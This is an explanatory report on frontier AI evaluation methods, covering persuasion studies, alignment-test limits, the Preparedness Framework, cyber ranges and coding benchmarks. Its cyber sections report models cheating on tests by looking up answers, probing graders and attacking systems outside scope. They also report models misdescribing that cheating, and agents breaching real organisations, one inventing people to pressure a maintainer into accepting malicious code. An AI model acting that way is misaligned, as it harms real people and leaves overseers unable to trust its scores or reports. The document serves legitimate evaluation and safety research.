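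A precise definition of success would help with weapons tests in both biology and chemistry. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) points out that earlier assessments by OpenAI and Anthropic relied on expert teams' qualitative judgements, without control groups, randomisation or statistical thresholds set in advance. One of its criteria is how often a model's instructions lead to success across different users, which testers can define exactly but can't measure with a real weapon.

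### Persuasion

Persuasion is easier to measure than its reputation suggests. Researchers at AISI and several universities ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first appeared June 2026).

In the opinion experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes, with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that in a control group, who chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included ordinary people, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, elite debaters and professional canvassers. The skilled groups could win cash prizes of up to £1,000 for doing well.

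| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI that beat them and seen what it would have said in their place. They matched it only when the researchers made it write at human speed and length. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without that limit and about 12 with it.

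The number of claims a model made predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. A persuasion test therefore measures whether the model changed participants' minds, and a model can score well by making many false claims.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with the control group, while a conversation with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years raised it by about 7 pence.

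These experiments have an exact outcome, can be run safely, and offer a better comparison with humans than most AI tests do. They are slower than software tests because each measurement requires a conversation with a paid participant. The larger difficulty is working out what the results mean for a real election or fraud.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the opinion experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers detectably affected a new donation decision after about four and a half months. A campaign could repeat its messages, but it would first have to get people to talk to its chatbot, and outside a paid study few people may give it 14 minutes. The experiments measure how persuasive a conversation is, but the harm also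 depends on how many people have one and how often.

### Alignment

Alignment is the hardest of the seven domains to test, partly because nobody can define success exactly. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that models should understand what people intend and value, rather than just follow instructions literally.

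A program can check whether a model followed a literal instruction, but checking whether it did what someone meant requires a judgement about that person. The values can also conflict, for example when a user wants help with a risky decision that is theirs to make. OpenAI also revised the document, so the same model could pass a test based on the old version and fail one based on the new version.

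Alignment tests also share the weakness of inability claims. Good results can't prove that a model will always behave well, however many there are, though a single serious failure can prove that it is misaligned in at least some situations. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi quotes one of the arguments OpenAI accepts for the safety of a powerful model, that it "consistently applies human values in novel settings". But testers can't take a representative sample of settings that nobody has thought of yet.

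Testing for rare failures takes a very large number of tasks, even in familiar settings. By the same arithmetic as for inability claims, showing that serious misbehaviour happens in fewer than one task in 100,000 would take about 300,000 tasks without an incident, and someone or something would have to judge each one correctly. Even if OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 coding tasks had produced no flags, it would have shown only that the rate was below about 1 in 18,000.

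Human performance is little help in interpreting alignment tests, because nobody knows how often human engineers would break the rules in the same simulations. A person who broke them also couldn't run thousands of copies of themselves, as a model can. Good behaviour is even weaker evidence when a model can recognise that it is being tested. Alignment tests help developers find particular failures to fix or guard against, but they can't certify that a model is safe.

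### Measurability as a condition for tracking a risk

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that the company tracks a capability if the risk it creates is measurable, as well as plausible, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. "Net new" means that people couldn't cause the same harm with tools that existed before frontier AI.

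OpenAI counts a risk as measurable if it can build or adopt evaluations of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". The scores must therefore rise and fall with the danger, so an easy way to grade answers is not enough on its own.

Three categories met the criteria in 2025: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI measures these for each major release and prepares safeguards for when a model crosses a threshold. Five other areas became research categories: long-range autonomy, sandbagging, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological capabilities. For these, OpenAI works on threat models and better tests.

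One objection is that this directs attention to whatever is easy to measure. Thezvi argues that OpenAI's framework covers only specific, named dangers, and that defending only against attacks one can describe in advance will fail. He objects to OpenAI's removal of "unknown unknowns", which the first version treated as a separate risk category. In his view, a developer must track risks long before they become serious, and a risk that nobody can measure yet may get attention too late.

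The framework contains part of OpenAI's reply. The research categories exist so that risks can move into the tracked group once the tests are good enough, and some already affect decisions. For example, if a model with High capabilities is able or inclined to undermine safeguards, OpenAI requires the safety case to hold up against that. To keep the tests from becoming too narrow, OpenAI combines automated evaluations, which it can run for every release, with occasional deeper studies that check whether the automated ones measure the right things. A trial like that of Hong and colleagues could serve as one of those studies.

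The criterion also matters in practice, because a commitment to add safeguards at a certain capability level means little if nobody can tell when a model has reached it. Without a measurement, a developer under commercial pressure could always say that its model was still well below that level.

Ease of measurement alone doesn't explain which categories OpenAI tracks. Its framework includes biology and AI self-improvement, which are both hard to measure. The most relevant biology tests take months. A model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a skilled mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. Researchers can measure persuasion rather well, but it is no longer in the framework. OpenAI deals with it through its Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

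Thezvi thinks the only criterion that could explain OpenAI's exclusion of persuasion is "instantaneous or irremediable". He rejects that explanation because people persuaded by a model may not want to undo the damage. The follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues gives OpenAI some support, since the effect of one conversation mostly faded. But the follow-up doesn't cover months of daily conversations, or a future model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests, which was the Critical level for persuasion in the first version of OpenAI's framework.

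The criterion thus leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion, the use of which outsiders can't easily check. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, notes that the framework doesn't discuss the details of the capability evaluations. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework again because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds, many of which dated from 2023.

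It is sensible to limit rules that trigger safeguards automatically to risks that can be measured, but a risk can be worth worrying about even if no one can measure it. The objection to using measurability to decide what to worry about is strongest when a developer treats the lack of a test as if it were a low score. For risks it can't measure, a developer can still take precautions that don't depend on a threshold, such as limiting what a model can access and monitoring what it does.

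### Whether checkable domains improve fastest

A common claim is that AI models improve most in domains where software can check their work. If so, test results go out of date soonest in the domains that are easiest to test.

Reinforcement learning needs a grade for every attempt, and an automated checker that uses little compute can supply millions of grades. The checker is less useful when the model never succeeds, because every attempt then gets the same grade.

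A checker also makes extra computation after training more useful. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of independent attempts and makes 50 of them. If it can use a checker to identify a correct answer, its chance of success is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. If it has to pick one of its answers at random, its chance is still 5%.

An unreliable checker limits the gain. Suppose the checker accepts every correct answer but also a share f of the wrong ones. When each attempt is correct with probability p, the chance that an accepted answer is correct is

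p / [p + (1 − p)f]

With p at 5% and f at 10%, this is about 34%. More attempts raise the chance that the checker accepts an answer, but not the chance that an accepted answer is right.

The evidence only partly supports this reasoning. In the AISI study of token budgets, extra computation helped a lot on cyber tasks, as expected, but also on Humanity's Last Exam, where a model often can't check its answer by running code.

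Results in medicinal chemistry show that it matters who can check the answers. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* introduces MedChemBench, a set of 99 problems from published research. In some parts, the model must assemble a molecule from drawings of its pieces, while in others it must choose between compounds or predict how they will behave in experiments. Infobae's *OpenAI creó una prueba para medir si la IA puede razonar* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra earned 95.4% of the credit for structures but about half for choosing compounds and predicting numerical properties.

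The graders could check both kinds of answer because they had the correct structures and the published measurements. The model could in principle check a structure it proposed by going over the atoms and bonds again, but it couldn't find out how fast liver enzymes break down a compound without an experiment. IT之家's *OpenAI 推出 MedChemBench 基准，评估 AI 辅助药物研发能力* reports that more reasoning raised overall scores, though large gaps between models remained. Each answer was a single attempt without tools, so the benchmark doesn't show how much a model would gain from testing its ideas. The structure problems may also have been easier.

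Biology complicates the claim further. Models have improved so much on written biology questions that many of these questions no longer distinguish stronger models from weaker ones, even though laboratory work is hard to check. This may be because biology includes both tasks that are easy to check and tasks that aren't. Virology questions have fixed answers that a developer can use for training and testing, while producing a virus doesn't. It is therefore more accurate to say that models improve fastest on checkable tasks, whatever the domain.

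Progress may seem faster in domains that are easy to measure partly because people notice it more easily there. If scores on hard-to-check work rise slowly, the models may be improving slowly, or the tests may be too small and noisy to detect the change. Hong and colleagues' trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds of success, so finding no difference in a trial of that size would be weak evidence that a new model is no more dangerous than the last.

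## Cybersecurity tests

Evaluators can usually check automatically whether an attack on a computer worked, which makes hacking easier to test than most dangerous abilities. They mainly ask a model questions about security, give it short puzzles in which it has to find a hidden string, or let it attack a simulated network. AISI began with questions in a chat window in 2023 and added harder tests as models improved, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

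### Questions, puzzles and simulated networks

A knowledge question might ask which of four settings would close a particular kind of security hole, and a program then compares the model's choice with an answer key. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists question sets among the tests that the institute grades automatically. Question sets are quick and cheap to run, and they can reveal that a model doesn't know the basics, which makes it unlikely to hack effectively. A high score is much less informative than a low one, because an attacker could find many of the answers in a textbook, and someone who can explain what a flaw is may still be unable to find one in an unfamiliar program.

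Capture-the-flag tasks test hacking skill directly. The evaluator builds a small target, such as a website or a compiled program, gives it a security weakness, and hides a string of letters and numbers, called a flag, in it. In principle, only someone who exploits the weakness can read the flag. The agent gets tools, rules and a token limit, and it works until it submits the flag or runs out of tokens. The checker only has to compare the submitted string with the flag, and each run scores one or zero. AISI averages about five runs per task in its recent tests.

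AISI sorts these tasks into four levels by the experience a person would need. An apprentice has less than a year of experience, for example, and an expert typically has more than ten. In late 2023, models succeeded at apprentice tasks less than 9% of the time. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at expert tasks 73% of the time.

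The British and American institutes used a related test, ExploitBench, when they jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

Puzzles like these test skills one at a time, while a real attacker must combine dozens of steps across many machines. Evaluators can test the whole sequence in a cyber range, which is a simulated network. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a 20-hour attack on a company network, with 32 steps from first exploring the network to taking it over completely.

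Evaluators score an agent on a range by the share of runs that reach the end and the average number of steps completed. McFadyen and colleagues explain that AISI tells the agent when it has finished the task but does not signal partial progress, so the step count gives evaluators more information without guiding the agent.

### Where a correct answer is also a useful one

In cybersecurity, a correct answer and a useful one are nearly the same thing. An exploit either gives the attacker control of the target or it doesn't, and a convincing explanation of a broken exploit is useless to both the attacker and whoever checks the exploit.

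On The Last Ones, an agent can set off any number of security alerts and still get full marks, while a real intruder who did that might lose access within minutes. A failed run can still be useful to an attacker. A model that completes 22 of the 32 steps has done much of a skilled person's work, and a skilled person could take over where it got stuck. The completion rate doesn't reflect this, which is a good reason to report the number of steps completed as well.

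The flag proves that the agent obtained the string but doesn't show how. An agent that found the answer online would score the same as one that broke into the target.

### Results on the ranges

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, which implies an average of about 18 in the seven it didn't finish. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

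AISI then received a newer checkpoint of the same model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the checkpoint had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

Cooling Tower focuses on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. The earlier checkpoint had failed on it after getting stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. AISI pointed out that this failure didn't necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial systems, since the model never reached them.

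Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. The exact 95% confidence interval for 3 successes in 10 attempts is 7% to 65%. A model with a true success rate of 7% would have only a 2.5% chance of succeeding three or more times, and one with a true rate of 65% would have only a 2.5% chance of succeeding three or fewer times. The table gives intervals calculated the same way for the other results, including those from Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range.

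| Range | Model | Runs completed | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
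| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

The intervals for the two Mythos checkpoints overlap a lot. If the checkpoints were equally good, a gap as large as three successes versus six would still appear about 37% of the time. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence that the newer one had improved, because no earlier model had completed that range. The first checkpoint could complete the attack, but the small samples leave its success rate uncertain.

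Long attacks also magnify small differences in reliability. Suppose all 32 steps are equally hard and independent, and the model succeeds at each with probability q. Then

P(completing the range) = q³²

A completion rate of 30% corresponds to a q of 96.3%, and a rate of 60% to 98.4%. A model that becomes about two percentage points more reliable at each step would therefore complete the range twice as often. The formula is a rough guide, since real steps vary in difficulty and agents can retry them, but it helps explain how a range can go from unsolved to routinely solved within a few model generations.

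OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete The Last Ones. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of general progress in areas such as programming and autonomy. If so, a developer can't skip cyber tests just because it didn't train its model to hack.

Zero Energy was meant to be much harder than The Last Ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the range has stronger security controls and no planted route through it. The agent therefore had to find weaknesses that the designers had not put there, as it would in a real network.

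The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the range took five months to build and secure, and that models solved it the first time AISI used it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts for the two Astra models, which succeeded in every run that wasn't cut short by an infrastructure problem.

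AISI saw the Astra models form hypotheses about the defences, design experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools. It had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. Because both models succeeded every time, their completion rates don't show which is better, but their times and costs do. According to Help Net Security, GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per success. GPT-6.2 Astra took about a third of the time and cost about two-fifths as much.

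### How fast the time horizon is growing

AISI also tracks cyber ability with time horizons, which it measures on its narrower tasks because it has too few ranges to fit a trend. It timed human experts on over a third of these tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. In a typical result, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, limited to 2.5 million tokens, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

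AISI then fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models over time. If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows each year by a factor of

2^(12/d)

In November 2025, AISI put the doubling time at 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a separate estimate by Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm that used METR's method and ten professional security experts.

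| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus, from 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, from 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did substantially better than both of AISI's trends predicted. In May, AISI couldn't tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

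The February estimate doesn't depend heavily on any single model. Leaving one out gives a doubling time of 4.1 to 5.0 months. The Lyptus figures give some further support, though the two groups use similar methods and could share the same errors. For example, both rely on how long people take to complete tasks, but AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly and have no trouble with others that people find hard.

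A more serious problem is that the suite has become too easy. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the low token limit, so the data can't show the task length at which it would start to fail.

Six tasks are also a small sample of the tasks that take experts a working day. A model that could solve only 61% of such tasks would still have about a 5% chance of solving all six. Evaluators would need to see the model solve 14 out of 14 tasks to conclude, with the same confidence, that it can solve at least 80% of them.

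AISI keeps the 2.5-million-token limit partly because success rates without it are too high to calculate a time horizon. In Koyejo's terms, the resulting horizons work better as a compass than as a certificate.

A better harness can also raise a model's score without any change to the model. AISI spent two weeks improving the harness for one leading model, using a separate set of practice tasks. The new harness raised the model's score on AISI's development set by nearly 10 percentage points. AISI's best harness reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised harness needed. A developer that tested a model only once, before release, would miss later improvements of this kind.

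### Cheating on capture-the-flag tasks

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) measures how often models try to reach the flag by a route the rules exclude. It counts an action as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or explicitly forbidden, and the model takes it as a shortcut to the goal. Cheating in this sense doesn't necessarily imply an intention to deceive. Common examples were searching the internet for solutions, attacking a system other than the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer.

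AISI examined 475 runs for each of five models. All five tried to cheat in at least some runs, though none had been instructed to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates. The margins of error in the table are at 95% confidence and assume that the runs are independent.

| Model | Runs with a detected attempt | Margin of error, in percentage points |
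|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 2.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 2.4 |

AISI found no clear relationship between capability and the rate of attempted cheating. It concluded that the details of a model's training have a large effect on that rate. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real, but the differences among the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance.

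To analyse so many runs, AISI used a separate language model, called a monitor, to read the full record of each run, including the agent's reasoning and actions, and flag cheating. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on examples of cheating that people had identified to estimate how many it missed. AISI describes the cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some attempts.

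The effect of these errors is easy to calculate. If a share t of runs really contain cheating, and the monitor misses a share m of those and wrongly flags a share f of the honest runs, then

detected rate = t(1 − m) + (1 − t)f

If the monitor missed 20% of cheating runs and never raised a false alarm, GPT-5.4's detected cheating rate of 14.1% would mean a true rate of 17.6%. If the monitor also wrongly flagged 3% of honest runs, Mythos Preview's detected rate of 7.8% would mean a true rate of about 6.2%. The detected rates are therefore lower bounds only if false alarms are rare, so AISI's work on reducing them is important.

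These rates include failed attempts to cheat. AISI's staff read the records of its published capability evaluations to check that cheating hasn't inflated the scores. As far as AISI knows, no model has cheated successfully in the results it reports, though the review could have missed some cases.

According to NIST, the American centre searched old logs of its agent evaluations with a similar tool and had people confirm the results. It found several cases in which an agent had cheated successfully, either by getting hold of a solution or by exploiting the way the grader worked.

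Evaluators can't reliably detect cheating by asking the model what it did. The models in AISI's study didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also unreliable evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. Some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead with it.

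Some kinds of cheating distort a score more than others. If an agent looks up a solution, counting its success would exaggerate the danger, because the agent has shown no hacking ability. Breaking into a neighbouring system does take hacking ability, though perhaps a different skill from the one the task was designed to test. It also shows that the agent may ignore limits on what it is allowed to attack. Evaluators should leave both results out of the score, but they should report the break-in separately to the developer.

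This checking takes time, which testers often lack before a release. AISI warns that pressure to work quickly could make it hard for outside evaluators to verify their results properly. In the worst case, cheating can invalidate an evaluation. It significantly affected METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### From simulated targets to real ones

Many public cyber tests are saturated. GPT-6 Astra, for example, got a perfect score on ExploitBench. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, says his company's agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. By the end of 2025, the company considered those benchmarks useless. Armadin sells AI-based security testing, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but AISI's difficulties with its own suite also support it.

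Models still have room to improve on harder tests. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite uses real systems and groups its challenges by predicted difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference is far too large to be chance. Most of the suite remains unsolved, so a developer can learn much more from this result than from another perfect score.

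The lack of defenders is a bigger problem for estimating real danger. The Last Ones has no security team and no defensive software. Suppose, for illustration, that defenders have a 5% chance of noticing an attacker at each of the 32 steps, and always stop the attack when they notice it. The chance of getting through unnoticed is 0.95³², or about 19%. A model that completes the undefended range in 60% of runs would then succeed in about 12%.

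Zero Energy is more realistic because it includes automated protection on its computers. But nobody monitored the network or responded to attacks, and AISI had turned off some standard protections that didn't work well in the simulation. The network was also small and had no real users or cloud services. A configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, although they still had no login credentials. AISI plans to correct this in the next version and test models from both outside and inside the network.

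Other features of the test may have lowered the models' scores. AISI thinks that a better harness, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve the results, and it describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's authority on cyber defence, stressed the limits of the results. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that they don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today, or that it could evade a capable security team.

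The two statements are compatible because AISI was describing the models' ability, which may well be greater than the test showed, while Haigh was describing the risk to organisations, which also depends on their defences. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The test's lack of defenders therefore gives little reassurance to an organisation without its own security team.

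AISI also tested the models with the developers' cyber safeguards switched off, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. SecurityWeek reports that in OpenAI's own testing, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get it to do forbidden cyber work, up from 59% for Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company can ban someone who keeps trying, so the true figure could be much lower.

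Safeguards on hosted models also offer little protection once an open-weight model has the same abilities. The AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind the leading closed models in cyber capability. It found a smaller gap in later tests. Pre-release results for a closed model therefore give defenders an idea of what attackers may soon be able to run without restrictions.

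Some people doubt that the scores mean much. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it considered the model so dangerous that it launched an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who accused the company of exaggerating, some of whom pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched the model on a range of cyber benchmarks. The match with GPT-5.5 is a fair reason to doubt that Mythos Preview is unique, but a weaker reason to doubt that it is dangerous, because both models could be dangerous.

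Evidence from real attacks would help more than another comparison of scores. The Jakarta Post reports that separate AI-assisted attacks have recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. But "assisted" can mean anything from drafting an email to running the whole attack, so these cases don't show how well the ranges predict what a model could do by itself.

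### When agents under test reached real systems

In 2026, tests run by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI led to unauthorised actions against real targets. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July during a cyber evaluation. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, which makes the attack an extreme case of cheating. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

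AISI discovered its own incident on 28 July, while comparing an existing range with a new one. It had done 122 runs across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, all on the live internet and directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

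In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI stopped the evaluation within about an hour of discovering the problem, and its investigation found no resulting harm.

The rate of nine runs in 43 (21%) isn't a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and the runs weren't independent, because later agents found and used things that earlier ones had left online. AISI also can't yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how likely such behaviour is outside a test.

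Faulty tasks made the problem worse. In some of the 122 runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules. In the most striking case in the cheating study, AISI had also accidentally made the task impossible, and the model tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems from outside. Faulty tasks don't explain every case, because some agents in the July tests misbehaved even though they had the information to solve the task properly. Still, evaluators should check that a task is solvable, both for safety and to get a meaningful score.

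AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that by 1 October AISI had made the changes it had promised and could resume most of its testing. AISI now controls internet access more tightly, monitors evaluations while they run, and has changed how it designs them. Staff must justify giving an agent internet access, which used to be the default on AISI's ranges. They also check that the intended solution works.

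Besides tightening its isolation and monitoring, OpenAI now requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it internally.

These precautions make the tests safer but can make them less realistic. AISI had originally allowed internet access because a human attacker would have it, and an agent that can't download a tool may fail at something it could otherwise do. AISI ran all its Zero Energy tests with the internet off, but the Astra models still succeeded, so the restriction doesn't weaken that result. If a future model fails under the same conditions, evaluators will have to find out whether it lacked the skill or only the tools. AISI hopes to reduce this problem with detailed network controls that keep the tests as realistic as is safe.

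## Agentic coding tests

In an agentic coding test, a model writes or repairs software by itself. Developers need to measure this ability before release partly because hacking ability tends to grow with programming ability, as AISI observed in its cyber tests. Much of AI research is also software work, so coding tests give early evidence of how much of it a model could automate. METR, for example, used one when it judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a low-risk improvement on earlier models in terms of automated AI research.

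### One SWE-bench task

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from real repairs to 12 open-source Python projects. One task comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Someone had filed an issue, a public report of a fault, because Django's login function queried the database even when nobody had supplied a username.

The agent gets the text of the issue and the project's repository (its full collection of code) from before the repair. It must produce a patch (a set of changes to the code). OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows the project's own patch, which added two lines that make the function stop at once if the username or password is missing.

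A checker then applies the agent's patch and runs two sets of tests that the agent hasn't seen. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the fault is fixed. For the Django issue, such a test could call the login function without a username and count the database queries. Tests in the second set pass both before and after a correct repair, so they catch a patch that breaks something else. The agent solves the task only if every test passes.

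Tasks like this take little work to produce because the project's developers have already written the issue, the repair and the tests. But they wrote the tests to check one particular repair, while a benchmark needs tests that accept any correct repair.

Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of computer work than SWE-bench, which mostly tests whether an agent can understand a large body of existing code and make a small, correct change. Terminal-Bench depends more on installing, configuring and running software. The agent gets an instruction and a command line, and a checker examines the state of the machine at the end. For example, the agent might have to get a broken web server running, and the checker would then request a page from it. Checking only the outcome is fairer to unusual solutions but can also let shortcuts through.

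### Faulty tests and remembered answers

OpenAI tried to remove flawed tasks from SWE-bench in 2024. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI later estimated that only 5% to 10% of the 500 were flawed.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped publishing scores on the benchmark and reported an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and at least 59.4% of these tasks had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

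| Fault | Share of audited tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details the issue doesn't mention | 35.5% | The tests need a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue |
| Tests check for extra features | 18.8% | The tests cover three repairs, but the issue describes one |
| Other faults | 5.1% | |

The 59.4% figure amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. It doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because faulty tasks are more common among those that models fail. If those 82 tasks could be solved only by luck or by already knowing the answer, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so the benchmark had little room left to measure real improvement.

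OpenAI also found contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that wasn't clearly specified in the issue. GPT-5.2 named the parameter in its reasoning and gave the approximate version of Django that had introduced it.

To see how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt models from three companies, over up to 15 turns, to draw out what they had memorized about the tasks. All three models reproduced the original patch or exact details of the issue for some tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced the Django login repair from a short hint, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both the issue and the patch from only a task's ID number.

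Faulty tests lower scores and contamination raises them. Both effects vary between models, so evaluators can't simply correct the total. OpenAI stood to gain from retiring the benchmark, since Anthropic's models had led it for most of its history, according to METR (2026). But OpenAI published its examples, and anyone can check them against the public code.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, on which the best models had improved from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, and a separate review with five engineers per task found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of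 the 731 tasks are broken.

The top score of 80.3% is therefore surprising. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score 70%, so at least 10 points must come from broken tasks. Weak tests that accept incomplete repairs can explain some of those points. The engineers considered weak tests the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the researchers working with agents did so in 4.1%.

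Weak tests probably don't account for all of the extra points. Models may also have guessed or known what the tests required. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which publishes rankings of models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from a project's commit history, the record of past changes to its code.

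OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks. This would cost more than collecting past bug fixes, but the developers would know that their tests had to accept correct solutions other than their own.

### METR's time horizon

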